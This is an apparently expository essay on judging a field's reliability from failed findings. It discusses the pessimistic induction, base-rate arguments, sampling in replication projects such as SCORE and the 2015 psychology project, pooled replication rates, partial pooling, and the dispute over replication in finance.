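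They make the same objection to realists who argue from the success of today's theories to their truth. Defenders of both arguments have resisted the objection. In *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, Saatsi (2005) defends the induction against Lewis and thinks realists should go back to disputing its premises. In *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, Henderson (2017) replies on the realist side that the charge wrongly assumes random sampling from a population of theories. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) stresses that realists are defending only well-established theories, a restricted group. But in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Dyck (2023) still sees little prospect for a purely probabilistic version of the realist argument.

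People who judge an experimental field are in a better position than either side. A person with a disease eventually shows symptoms, which reveal whether the test was right. Magnus and Callender note that a true theory just goes on being true, with no similar sign to confirm it. Experimental findings are more like the patients, because researchers can retest them and so estimate a field's track record without assuming in advance how reliable it is.

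### Rival theories of one question

Step 3 also treats theories as independent, like coin tosses, but Ruhmkorff objects that many of them are rivals. If Hercule Poirot clears his first five suspects, he becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Likewise, when only one of several competing theories can be true, refuting one improves the chances of those that remain.

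The pessimist can reply that the true theory may not be among the candidates. Ruhmkorff explores this with an urn that starts with 100 balls. One ball is red and stands for the true theory, and there is a 10% chance that it fell out before anyone began drawing. Each white ball drawn stands for a refuted theory.

| White balls drawn | Chance that the red ball has leaked out | Chance that the next draw is red |
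|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 53% | 4.7% |
| 99 | 92% | 8.3% |

Both sides are partly right. As failures accumulate, the next theory becomes more likely to be true than the first one was, but it also becomes more likely that nobody has thought of the true theory. Which effect matters more depends on the initial chance of a leak. If it had been 0.1% instead of 10%, the last draw would have a 91% chance of being red after the same 99 failures. The model is also simpler than science, because scientists do not start with a complete list of candidates. Ruhmkorff concludes that a run of refuted theories does not by itself require pessimism about the next one.

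This objection is weaker when a field's failures are individual findings on separate questions. If a finding about willpower fails, that does not make a finding about memory more likely to be true. Findings on separate questions may still come from one laboratory or rely on one method, which tends to make them fail together. If five failed findings all used the same faulty questionnaire, they are closer to one piece of evidence about the field than to five.

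### Five failures out of how many?

Even if the five failures are independent, they mean little until we know how many results the critic looked through to find them. Suppose that celebrated results fail 20% of the time in a sound field and 60% of the time in an unsound one. A failure is then three times as likely in the unsound field, and a result that holds up is half as likely (40% against 80%). Five failures on their own favour "unsound" by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, but each celebrated result that held up halves this ratio.

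| Celebrated results tested | Failed | Held up | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Unsound, by 243 to 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | Unsound, by about 7.6 to 1 |
| 13 | 5 | 8 | Neither, to any real extent |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | Sound, by about 4 to 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | Sound, by about 135 to 1 |

Someone who initially gave the field a 50% chance of being sound should be 88% confident that it is unsound if the critic's five failures came from ten results, but only 19% confident if the same five came from fifteen.

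The newspaper reader is in effect using the top row. That would be right if the five failures were the only celebrated psychology findings anyone had tested, but the reader has never counted the others. In a field with 100 celebrated results, about 20 would fail if the field were sound and about 60 if it were unsound. A critic could easily find five failures in either case, so a list of five is almost no evidence that the field is unsound.

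To calculate a failure rate, the critic could choose a set of results before finding out which ones held up, such as every experiment described in a standard textbook from a given year. Results that nobody has retested would count as neither failures nor successes. The rate would still describe only the field's famous results, which may differ from the rest because of publicity and fashion.

### What one famous failure can show

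A famous failure is more than an anecdote when the field itself made the result into an exemplar, a well-known case that people take to stand for the whole. If researchers taught the result to students, gave its discoverer prizes and built further studies on it, they had many opportunities to notice that it was wrong. A failed exemplar can therefore show that a field's checks do not work, even though it is weak evidence of how often the field's results are wrong.

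The ether was an exemplar of this kind. Laudan recalls Maxwell's remark that it was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Ether theories had passed demanding tests, but their predictions could be correct even though there was no ether. This one case therefore shows that successful predictions can't establish that a theoretical entity exists, whatever share of nineteenth-century physics was wrong.

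The fame of a single error is much weaker evidence, because even good checks miss some errors. If a field produces 200 false results and each has only a 1% chance of getting past its checks into the textbooks, the chance that at least one gets in is still 87%. With checks ten times worse, it would be practically certain, so a single textbook error hardly helps to tell good checks from bad ones. A case becomes informative when people can trace how the error got through and several conditions hold.

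A famous failure is evidence about a field only if the failure is well established and the result passed through the field's normal procedures. If an editor had waived the usual review for Bem's paper on precognition, its failure would have been evidence about that editor and much less about social psychology.

For a failure to count against a field, researchers must also have been able to catch the error with the tools of the time. Any reader could see that the hormone-therapy study was not randomised, but it took a large trial to overturn the finding. The case is a strong warning against relying on non-randomised studies, but weaker evidence that medicine cannot correct itself, since medical researchers ran the trial.

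The failure of a famous finding is more revealing about its field when many studies had appeared to confirm it. If an effect does not exist, about one properly conducted test in 40 will still produce a significant result in the predicted direction. So 100 published confirmations of a non-existent effect would imply about 4,000 tests, nearly all of them unpublished, unless researchers had adjusted their analyses or shared some other error. Either way, something went wrong in many studies by many people, which the original author's mistake cannot explain.

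Finally, the checks that failed must be the ones that other results in the field depend on. If journals have since changed their rules, the case is evidence about work published under the old rules. If only one specialty used the faulty method, the rest of the discipline may be unaffected.

When a case meets all these conditions, outsiders have good reason to trust the field's approval less. They still cannot work out its failure rate, because that also depends on how many false results reach the checks. A field that mostly tests ideas that are likely to be true could have poor checks and still publish few errors. Magnus and Callender advise philosophers to study particular cases for their own sake and not as proxies for the whole of science, which would require a separate argument that the cases are representative.

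## How replication projects sample a field

The organisers of a systematic replication project choose the papers in advance and report every retest they finish, so their results show what share of the retested findings held up, which a list of famous failures cannot show. If they can retest a random sample, 100 findings will usually give a replication rate within about ten percentage points of the field's true rate, whether the field has published a thousand findings or a million.

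Organisers rarely manage to replicate a fair sample of a field's studies. They can draw papers at random, but someone with the right skills, equipment and time then has to volunteer to repeat each study. Volunteers pass over some papers, so the studies that get repeated can be a biased sample even when the original list was fair.

### From 3,900 papers to 164

A good example is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), the programme behind *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it to find ways to predict which published claims would hold up, and the retests provided the results to check those predictions against. The organisers chose 62 well-known journals and took a stratified random sample of their papers from 2009 to 2018, keeping each journal and year in proportion.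 Every paper had to contain a quantitative claim of a positive result, based on data about people or human organisations.

| Stage | Papers | How papers reached this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had a suitable claim | 3,900 | Stratified random sampling |
| Eligible for replication | 1,500 | 600 drawn at random from the first 3,000 papers, plus all 900 papers from a second phase |
| Replication started | 198 | A team with the expertise and resources took the paper on |
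| Replication completed | 164 | The team finished |

Selection was random only through the second row. After that, feasibility and the supply of willing teams determined which papers were retested, and nobody started a replication for 87% of the eligible papers. Psychologists volunteered most readily. Their discipline supplied 24% of the 3,900 papers but 35% of the completed replications, while the shares of education and political science shrank.

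This imbalance between disciplines hardly affects the overall result. If each discipline had kept its original share, the replication rate would have been 49.8% instead of the 49.3% that Tyner and colleagues reported. Selection within disciplines is more worrying, because nobody can correct for it by reweighting. If only 35% of the 1,336 eligible papers without a completed retest would have replicated, the rate for all 1,500 would be 37%. If 65% would have replicated, it would be 63%. The published confidence interval of 43.8% to 54.7% accounts only for chance, not for differences between the papers that teams chose and the ones they left.

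Some reassuring evidence suggests that these differences are not huge. Retests succeeded about equally often whether teams collected new data, which can be expensive (47.8%), or tested the claim on existing data that the original authors had not used (51.4%). But both groups include only papers that somebody was able to retest, so we can learn little from the comparison about papers that nobody retested.

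### Half of the papers replicated

Each team asked the original authors for their materials, wrote a plan, and sent it to reviewers, who included an original author if one agreed to take part. The team then registered the plan publicly before starting. Teams did not have to copy every detail. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

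The headline figure of 49.3% is the share of papers whose claims were significant again in the same direction. When a paper had several claims tested, the researchers divided that paper's weight equally among them, which is why the total is 80.8 successful papers out of 164. When they counted each of the 274 claims separately, 55.1% replicated. This figure is higher because claims from papers with many tested claims replicated more often than the rest.

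In 40.4% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction from the original. Even if none of the effects existed, chance would produce a reversal in only about one in 40 retests, so some of these reversals may reflect real differences between the original and new studies, or a mistake in one of them.

Effects also shrank. The researchers converted most results to correlations, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so the typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation originally and about 1% when replicated.

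The project retested only positive results, which tend to overestimate effects, so some shrinkage was bound to happen. To find out how much this rule had contributed, the team listed every outcome in 200 of the papers, whether significant or not. About 90% of the 3,066 outcomes were significant, so the rule had excluded only about one result in ten. Most of the selection for positive results must therefore have happened earlier, in what researchers tested, wrote up and got published.

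The replications were large enough that roughly 93% should have succeeded if all the original estimates had been accurate, but most of those estimates were too big. The median replication had 545 participants or other units, enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time but a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested effects that are real but weak.

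### Why the tests of success disagree

SCORE's thirteen tests gave very different success rates. Comparing the usual significance test with the two that gave the lowest and highest rates is enough to show why.

The test with the lowest success rate, 28.6%, was whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. The test with the highest success rate, 74.8%, was whether the original and new data combined gave a statistically significant result.

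Take an original study with the project's typical numbers, a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and three possible replications of it.

| Replication | Significant again? | New 95% interval | Does it contain 0.25? | Merged data significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.10, 545 people | Yes | 0.02 to 0.18 | No | Yes |
| Correlation of 0.05, 545 people | No | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
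| Correlation of 0.10, 100 people | No | −0.10 to 0.29 | Yes | Yes |

The significance test checks whether an effect exists, and the interval test checks whether the original study got its size right. A large replication that confirms a real but smaller effect, like the one in the first row, therefore passes the significance test and fails the interval test. The small replication in the third row fails the significance test but passes the interval test, only because its estimate is so imprecise that almost any moderate effect would fit. This is perverse, because the team could make success more likely by recruiting fewer people.

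All three replications pass the merged test because the original study's result is strong enough to make the combined result significant. This would be true even if the large replication had found a negligible correlation of 0.01.

Another of the thirteen tests deals with replications that are too imprecise to settle anything. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an inconclusive replication is not a failed one. It recommends calling a replication failed only if the new data rule out any effect large enough that the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting it. By this "small telescopes" test, about 69% of the SCORE papers did not fail. The replication in the second row of the table would not fail either, although its result was not significant.

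### How much one retest can settle

In September 2026, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás published *Evaluation of replication success*, which tested how far such verdicts can be trusted. They calculated how often six of the methods would give the right answer for known true effects, using sample sizes like those in SCORE. When the true effect was zero or small, the methods did badly unless both studies were large. The best of them worked when each study had more than about 2,000 participants, but the median original study had 218. A large replication could not fully make up for a small original, because the original's estimate of the effect was still imprecise.

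They suggest estimating each effect's size from both studies together, while correcting for the fact that the original was chosen because it was significant. In the worst case they tried, a merged test without that correction found an effect 73% of the time when there was none.

Van Aert and colleagues then reanalysed the 225 pairs of SCORE results that could be expressed as correlations. The ordinary merged test found an effect in 81.3% of them. Their best-performing corrected method found one in 72.9%, and an older corrected method with less statistical power found one in 59.2%. With every method, the average correlation was about 0.2, and the most common values were around 0.07.

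This makes it harder to conclude from the 49.3% that half of the findings are false. Many claims that failed the usual test may involve a real effect that was too weak for the replication to detect. But anyone who cites the 72.9% to defend the social sciences also has to accept the reanalysis's finding that many of those effects are much smaller than the original papers reported and may be too small to matter in practice.

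The reanalysis is itself limited because it counts claims rather than papers and assumes that both studies in a pair measured the same true effect. One of its methods classed the effect in each pair as absent, small, medium or large, but for 22.7% of pairs it could not favour any of the four with reasonable confidence. A single failed retest in SCORE is therefore weak grounds for dropping a particular paper from a reading list. The project's average still has some value, since errors in individual verdicts can partly cancel out over 164 papers.

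### Checks on the original data

Two other SCORE teams went back to the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a random sample of 600 papers from the 62 journals and tried to reproduce the published numbers with the same analysis. They could not test most of the papers, because only 144 (24%) had available data. The team obtained source data for another 38 and tested 143 papers in total. It matched the published numbers exactly in 53.6% of these, and at least approximately in 73.5%. An approximate match was one within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original P value.

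The sample depended on which authors were willing to share their data. Miske and colleagues report that economics and political science made up 31% of the 600 papers but about half of those the team tested. Papers in these two disciplines also reproduced more often, so the overall reproduction rate would probably have been somewhat lower if every author had shared data.

Sharing data and code also made a large difference. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives a success rate of about 91% for papers with both, against 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The original authors don't deserve blame for the whole gap, because a team that has to guess how somebody prepared census data five years earlier can easily guess wrong.

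The third team, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), studied how much results depend on the analyst. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, they gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five researchers, who independently decided how to analyse them. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions varied less. In 74% of the reanalyses the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original paper, in 24% the researcher found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% the effect went the other way.

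The three projects measure different things on different subsets of papers, so their results don't combine into one grade for social science. The Center for Open Science also reports that a paper's result on one check is only weakly related to its results on the others, so a paper whose numbers reproduce perfectly may still describe an effect that other researchers can't find.

### Earlier projects and what their samples represent

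SCORE followed several smaller projects, which people often quote as if they gave the replication rate of a whole discipline. The best known is the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which 270 authors repeated 100 studies. They started from the 488 articles published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. To stop volunteers from picking whatever they liked, the organisers released articles in small batches, beginning with the first 20 from each journal. They eventually released 158 articles. Teams claimed 111 and finished 100 replications in time. By default, teams repeated each article's last experiment, on the theory that the first was more likely to be a preliminary demonstration.

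Most of the unclaimed articles needed unusual participants, such as macaques or people with autism, or equipment such as brain scanners. The sample therefore leans towards studies that an ordinary laboratory could repeat cheaply. Still, teams completed retests for about 63% of the articles they could choose from, compared with 11% in SCORE. SCORE began with a much broader and fairer list of papers, but volunteers had far more influence over which ones ended up in the results.

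Of the 97 positive original findings, 35 (36%) were significant again in the same direction. The Open Science Collaboration had expected about 89 if every original effect were real and accurately estimated. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. As in SCORE, other tests produced different success rates, from 39% when the replicating teams judged for themselves to 68% when the original and new data were combined.

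Camerer and colleagues, in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), avoided the problem of volunteers by choosing a set of studies small enough to repeat in full. They repeated all 18 laboratory experiments that met their criteria in two top economics journals from 2011 to 2014, and 11 (61%) replicated. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 80%. Most economists do not run laboratory experiments, so the project has little bearing on other kinds of research, such as minimum wage studies that use employment records.

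*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on a project to repeat laboratory and animal experiments from high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. The organisers planned to cover 193 experiments from 53 papers but finished 50 from 23, partly because the papers left out details that a second laboratory would need. Across the 112 effects with the necessary statistics, the average size fell from 5.41 standard deviations in the original experiments to 1.19 in the replications. Of the 97 positive effects among these, 40% passed at least three of five tests of replication.

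| Project | Where the papers came from | How the final sample arose | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | Three leading journals, 2008 | Volunteers chose from small batches | 36% |
| Economics, 2016 | Laboratory experiments in two leading journals, 2011–2014 | Every eligible study | 61% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | High-impact papers, 2010–2012 | Experiments that proved possible to repeat | 40% |
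| SCORE, 2026 | 62 well-known journals, 2009–2018 | Volunteers chose from a mostly random list | 49% |

The figures in the last column are most useful as separate estimates for four particular sets of papers. They don't show that economists are more careful than cancer biologists, because the cancer figure comes from a different test of success and covers famous papers. An experiment on mice can also go wrong in ways that a bargaining game between students cannot.

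### The dispute over the 2015 result

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) soon disputed the psychology result in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They alleged three statistical errors and concluded that the data were consistent with "quite high" reproducibility. One complaint was that a replication draws on different people from the original study, so some replications of true findings will fail by chance. Another was that single replications lacked power. Many Labs, an earlier project that pooled data from dozens of laboratories for each finding, had confirmed most of the findings it tested.

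Their third complaint was that some teams had departed from the original methods in ways that biased the results towards failure. They noted that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, but only about 15% of the time otherwise.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, accusing the critics of statistical misconceptions and of drawing causal conclusions from selected correlations. The endorsement gap has other possible explanations. Some of the authors who had not endorsed a plan had not answered, and authors who doubt their own finding may be slower to approve an attempt to repeat it. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to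 the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues were "delighted" that the other side had given up pessimism, but gave less attention to its rejection of their optimism.

The first complaint is partly valid. Even if the true effect is the same in both studies, chance will often put the original estimate outside the new confidence interval. The Open Science Collaboration allowed for this and calculated that the interval should contain the original estimate in 78.5% of cases, but it did so in 41.1% of the 73 studies where they could do the calculation. Real differences between the two groups of participants would lower the expected figure, but they would have to be substantial to explain a gap of that size.

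Later evidence has weakened the other two complaints. In *Many Labs 5* (2020), Ebersole and colleagues revisited ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors. They revised the plans with help from expert reviewers and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories, with a median of more than 1,200 participants for each finding. The revised versions did hardly any better, with a median correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the unrevised versions and 0.37 for the original studies. SCORE also had far larger samples than the 2015 project, and still only about half of its papers replicated. A few replications may have failed because a team botched them, but this no longer looks like a good explanation for most of the failures.

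### Selective reporting by replication projects

Replication researchers often blame journals for preferring striking results, but their own projects could suffer from the same preference. Villaseñor and Nax (2026) looked into this in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* by collecting 31 replication projects in psychology, psychiatry, behavioural ecology and the social sciences. Replication rates varied widely between projects, and within a project depending on the test. They found no overall improvement over time, and no robust link between a project's replication rate and its field or the impact of the journals.

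They compared the usual significance test with one that counted a replication as successful if its confidence interval overlapped with the original study's. This overlap test is easier to pass than the interval test described above. In the first row of the earlier table, the original study's interval would run from 0.12 to 0.37 and the replication's from 0.02 to 0.18. The two overlap, so the replication would pass, even though its interval does not contain the original estimate. "Comparing confidence intervals" can therefore refer to two quite different tests.

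Villaseñor and Nax checked for selective reporting with funnel plots, which plot each project's result against its precision. Without selective reporting, large projects should cluster around the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. The plot for the overlap test suggested that projects were more likely to report the figure when it was extreme. Researchers who have calculated two rates might publish the more dramatic one, whether it makes the field look terrible or surprisingly healthy.

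This is suggestive at best. Projects cover different topics, and if the small ones study unusually weak or solid areas, the funnel plot will look odd even though nobody has hidden anything. With only 31 projects, the question is unlikely to be settled. As a precaution, readers can be more suspicious of a project that gives one rate than of one that gives several side by side, as SCORE and the 2015 project did.

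### What the projects leave out

SCORE required papers to report a positive result, so even a perfect retest of every eligible paper would not show how often social scientists are right when they report finding no effect. The cancer project included some null results, and 12 of the 15 it could assess held up. Fifteen is too few to conclude much, but null results might be more reliable than positive ones, since they had to get published without a striking finding.

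None of the four projects covered qualitative research, such as interviews and ethnography. SCORE excluded it by requiring a statistical test. It isn't clear what would count as replicating an ethnography, since a second researcher who visits the same village twenty years later will meet different people and have no P value to compare. The 49.3% leaves out a good deal of what sociologists do, so it doesn't measure the reliability of sociology as a whole.

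All four projects also drew on prominent journals. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that the replication rate could be higher or lower in less prominent ones, and there is little evidence either way. The rate for newer papers is also uncertain. SCORE stopped at papers from 2018, and the Center for Open Science points out that many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code. Such reforms might have raised the rate, though SCORE found no significant trend over the ten years it covered.

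The hardest gap to fill is expensive research. A volunteer team can hardly afford to repeat a study that follows children for twenty years, or one that needs a brain scanner and a rare group of patients. Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why such studies would be more replicable than cheap ones, or less. Expensive studies often have few participants, which makes their significant results more likely to be inflated, but researchers who get only one chance to collect data may plan more carefully. Finding out which matters more will require a funder willing to pay for the replications.

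## What one average hides about different kinds of research

The 36% from the 2015 psychology project and SCORE's 49% are both pooled rates, single averages taken over groups of papers that may differ in reliability. To calculate one, multiply each group's replication rate by its share of the papers, then add up the results. For groups with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and replication rates r₁, r₂ and so on:

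pooled rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each group's share of the sample hardly affects the pooled rate when the groups have similar rates. This is why SCORE's figure would have moved by only half a point if each discipline had kept its original share. When the rates are far apart, two projects can find the same rate in every group and still report very different averages because their samples had different mixes.

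### Social and cognitive psychology

The 2015 project drew its studies from *Psychological Science*, a general psychology journal, and from one leading specialist journal each in social psychology and cognitive psychology (the study of memory, attention and reasoning). The organisers chose these journals partly to allow comparisons between subdisciplines, according to their paper, as reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*. The results differed greatly between the two subfields.

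| Studies that replicated | Social | Cognitive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist journal | 7 of 31 (23%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 20 of 58 (34%) |
| *Psychological Science* | 7 of 24 (29%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| Total | 14 of 55 (25%) | 21 of 42 (50%) | 35 of 97 (36%) |

Social psychology supplied 57% of the studies and cognitive psychology 43%, so the pooled rate is 0.57 × 25% + 0.43 × 50%, or about 36%. Neither subfield had a rate of 36%. With the same two subfield rates, the pooled rate would have been 45% if 20% of the studies had been social, and 30% if 80% had been.

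The gap between the subfields is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 44, so its size is uncertain but chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The same pattern appears within *Psychological Science*, so it isn't just a difference between two specialist journals. But 55 studies from two journals in a single year are limited evidence for judging social psychology as a whole.

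A changing mix of subfields can also hide progress. Suppose a discipline starts with 20% of its papers in a weak subfield, where 25% of findings replicate, and 80% in a stronger one, where 50% do. Its overall replication rate is 45%. Ten years later both subfields have improved by five percentage points, to 30% and 55%, but the weak one now produces 80% of the papers. The overall rate has fallen to 35%, so anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that standards had slipped.

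Psychology's replication rate rose from 36% in 2015 to 49% in SCORE, which covered a wider range of psychology. If social psychology still replicated at 25% and the rest at 50%, a change of mix could produce 49% only if about 4% of the papers were social psychology. Either SCORE included other subfields with higher rates, or the rates themselves were different, or the difference is partly luck. With samples of 97 and 58, luck could account for all of it.

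### How much one bad group can explain

The pooled replication rate limits how much of a discipline's poor record its defenders can blame on one bad subfield. If the whole discipline replicates at rate R, and the subfield has a share b of the papers and replicates at rate r, the rest must replicate at (R − br)/(1 − b).

Suppose 49% of a discipline's papers replicate, and 30% of its papers come from a subfield where only 15% do. The replication rate for the rest is (0.49 − 0.30 × 0.15)/0.70, or about 64%. Even if a defender of the discipline excludes that subfield, more than a third of the remaining papers fail to replicate.

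A defender who wants to show that the rest of the field is very good has to assign much more of the literature to the bad group. The table gives the share required.

| Rate claimed for the rest | If the bad group never replicates | If it replicates at 15% | If it replicates at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 38% | 47% |
| 80% | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| 90% | 46% | 55% | 63% |

With an overall replication rate of 49%, the bad subfield would have to make up about 46% of the literature for the rest to reach 90%, even if none of its findings replicated. If its findings replicated as often as social psychology's did in 2015, it would have to make up 63%, which is most of the discipline. A small subfield can explain very little of the low average, because removing 10% of the papers can raise the rate to 54% at most.

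The limit is uncertain because the pooled rate is uncertain. SCORE's 49% for psychology comes from 58 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 61%. With the same bad group as before, the rate for the rest could be anywhere from 46% to 81%.

A defender also has to take all the rates from the same test of success, not the discipline's rate from a generous test and the bad group's from a strict one. By SCORE's most generous test, which merged the old and new data, 74.8% of papers succeeded. If the bad group makes up 30% of papers and replicates at 15%, the formula then gives a rate of just over 100% for the rest, which is impossible.

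### Six disciplines in SCORE

SCORE is the best source for comparing disciplines because its teams followed one procedure across all six. The table shows the results from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* and a rough 95% range for each rate, calculated as if every paper had simply passed or failed. Some counts are fractions because papers with several claims could partly succeed.

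| Discipline | Papers that replicated | Rate | Rough 95% range | Median correlation, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 37–83% | 0.15, 0.11 |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 29–74% | 0.16, 0.05 |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 30–72% | 0.10, 0.03 |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 37–61% | 0.29, 0.11 |
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 32–63% | 0.24, 0.10 |
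| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 25–62% | 0.28, 0.13 |

The differences between the six disciplines are not statistically significant (P = 0.76). If all six had the same true rate, chance would produce at least this much spread about three times in four. Psychology, which has had most of the bad publicity, is in the middle.

However, the samples are too small to show that the disciplines are alike. Education's rate is 21 points higher than that of economics, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points in favour of economics to 53 points in favour of education, so the evidence is consistent with either no difference or a huge one.

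The order of the disciplines also depends on the measure. When Tyner and colleagues counted each claim separately, the rates ranged from 45.5% to 71.4%, and the differences were still not significant (P = 0.13). Education was again highest, but sociology was now lowest, with 15 successes in 33 claims. The order changes again when effect sizes are compared. The median correlation in education's replications was 73% as large as in the original studies. The figure was 46% in economics, which had come last in the earlier count, 38% in psychology, and about 30% in political science and sociology.

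Part of the explanation may be that the disciplines were retested in different ways. Most replications in business and psychology collected new data, while most in education and sociology used existing datasets. Studies retested on existing data had smaller original effects (a median correlation of 0.13, against 0.28 for those retested on new data), and their effects shrank less. Comparing sociology with psychology therefore partly means comparing analyses of large surveys with experiments. Both kinds of retest succeeded about half the time, so the kind of retest matters more for effect sizes than for the headline success rates.

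None of this shows how much subfields differ within a discipline. Psychology's 49% could come from subfields that all replicate at about 49%, or from equal numbers of papers in subfields that replicate at 25% and 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between social and cognitive psychology, a project would need about 58 papers from each subfield, as many as SCORE retested in all of psychology. SCORE's papers span about a dozen subdisciplines, such as marketing, criminology and public administration, averaging about 14 papers each. A rate based on 14 papers has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. SCORE's results are therefore consistent with large differences among subfields but can't establish them.

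### A better record in personality psychology

The strongest sign that subfields of psychology differ in reliability comes from personality research. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), the psychologist Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between personality traits and outcomes such as relationships, work and health. The typical sample had about 1,500 people. He found that 87% of the replication attempts were significant in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals.

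This rate is far above psychology's in either of the large projects. It also fits the machine-scored estimates, in which personality psychology scored higher than social psychology, although those scores may partly reflect writing style. But Soto took the links from a review of the literature rather than drawing papers at random from journals, so they were closer to the claims that specialists rely on than to everything the subfield publishes. A similar list of well-established findings from social psychology might also replicate more than 25% of the time. The gap between Soto's result and the 2015 project's therefore combines a difference between subfields with a difference in how the researchers chose the findings.

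A discipline's poor average isn't offset by one good subfield or fully explained by one bad one. If research of this kind made up 10% of a discipline with a 49% replication rate, the other 90% would replicate at about 45%.

### Partial pooling

Someone who wants to judge a finding in education could use SCORE's rate for education, 63%, or its rate for all six disciplines, 49%. The overall rate is more precise but may not apply to education, and the education rate comes from only 13 papers. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each group's rate from its own data and the other groups' data, giving the other groups more weight when the group has little data of its own.

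One simple version adds imaginary papers to each discipline, which replicate at the overall rate. The right number depends on how much the disciplines' true rates differ. If those rates typically lie about 8 points from the overall average, each discipline should get about 40 imaginary papers. Education then has 8.2 real successes and 19.7 imaginary ones out of 53 papers, so its estimate falls from 63% to 53%. Economics rises from 42.5% to 47%. Psychology barely changes because its rate was already close to the average.

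If disciplines differed more than this, the average should count for less and each discipline's own results for more. Researchers can estimate the typical difference by checking whether the groups' rates are more spread out than chance would make them. In SCORE the rates are no more spread out than that, so there is little reason in the data to treat education as special. But with only six groups, the estimate is very rough.

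Partial pooling also requires deciding which groups belong together. It makes sense to use data from sociology to help estimate the reliability of education research if both fields mostly analyse surveys of people, but it would be odd to use data from particle physics.

### The dispute over finance

The choice of what to pool can reverse the verdict on a whole field. In finance, for example, researchers have published hundreds of "anomalies", also called factors, which are features of companies that seem to predict the returns on their shares. One such feature is a low share price relative to the company's assets. To test an anomaly, researchers sort companies by the feature and calculate what an investor would have earned by buying shares in those at one end and betting against those at the other.

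In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 of these anomalies. Only 35% had a t-statistic of at least 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. (The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.) When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to allow for the many anomalies researchers had tried, only 18% passed.

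Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors, many of them also in the earlier collection, and found that about 82% of those with a significant original result replicated.

One bad group only partly explains the low replication rate. Of the 452 anomalies, 106 concerned trading frictions, such as how easily investors can buy and sell a share, and 96% of these failed. Without them, the replication rate would have been about 45% instead of 35%.

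Most of the gap comes from other choices. Jensen and colleagues used more years of data, a somewhat different list of factors and differently built portfolios, which together raised the rate from 35% to about 56%. Hou and colleagues had weighted companies by market value, because very small companies are about 60% of listed companies but only about 3% of the market's value. Jensen and colleagues also gave larger companies more weight, but capped it so that a few very large ones would not dominate. They sorted companies into three groups instead of ten, which makes each portfolio less dependent on a few companies. Hou and colleagues had also often counted one feature several times, once for each length of time an investor might hold the shares.

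Leaving out factors that the original papers had not found significant raised the rate again, to about 61%. This exclusion is hard to object to, since those papers had claimed no significant effect to replicate. So about 26 of the 47 points between the two headline figures come from how the researchers built the portfolios and which factors they counted.

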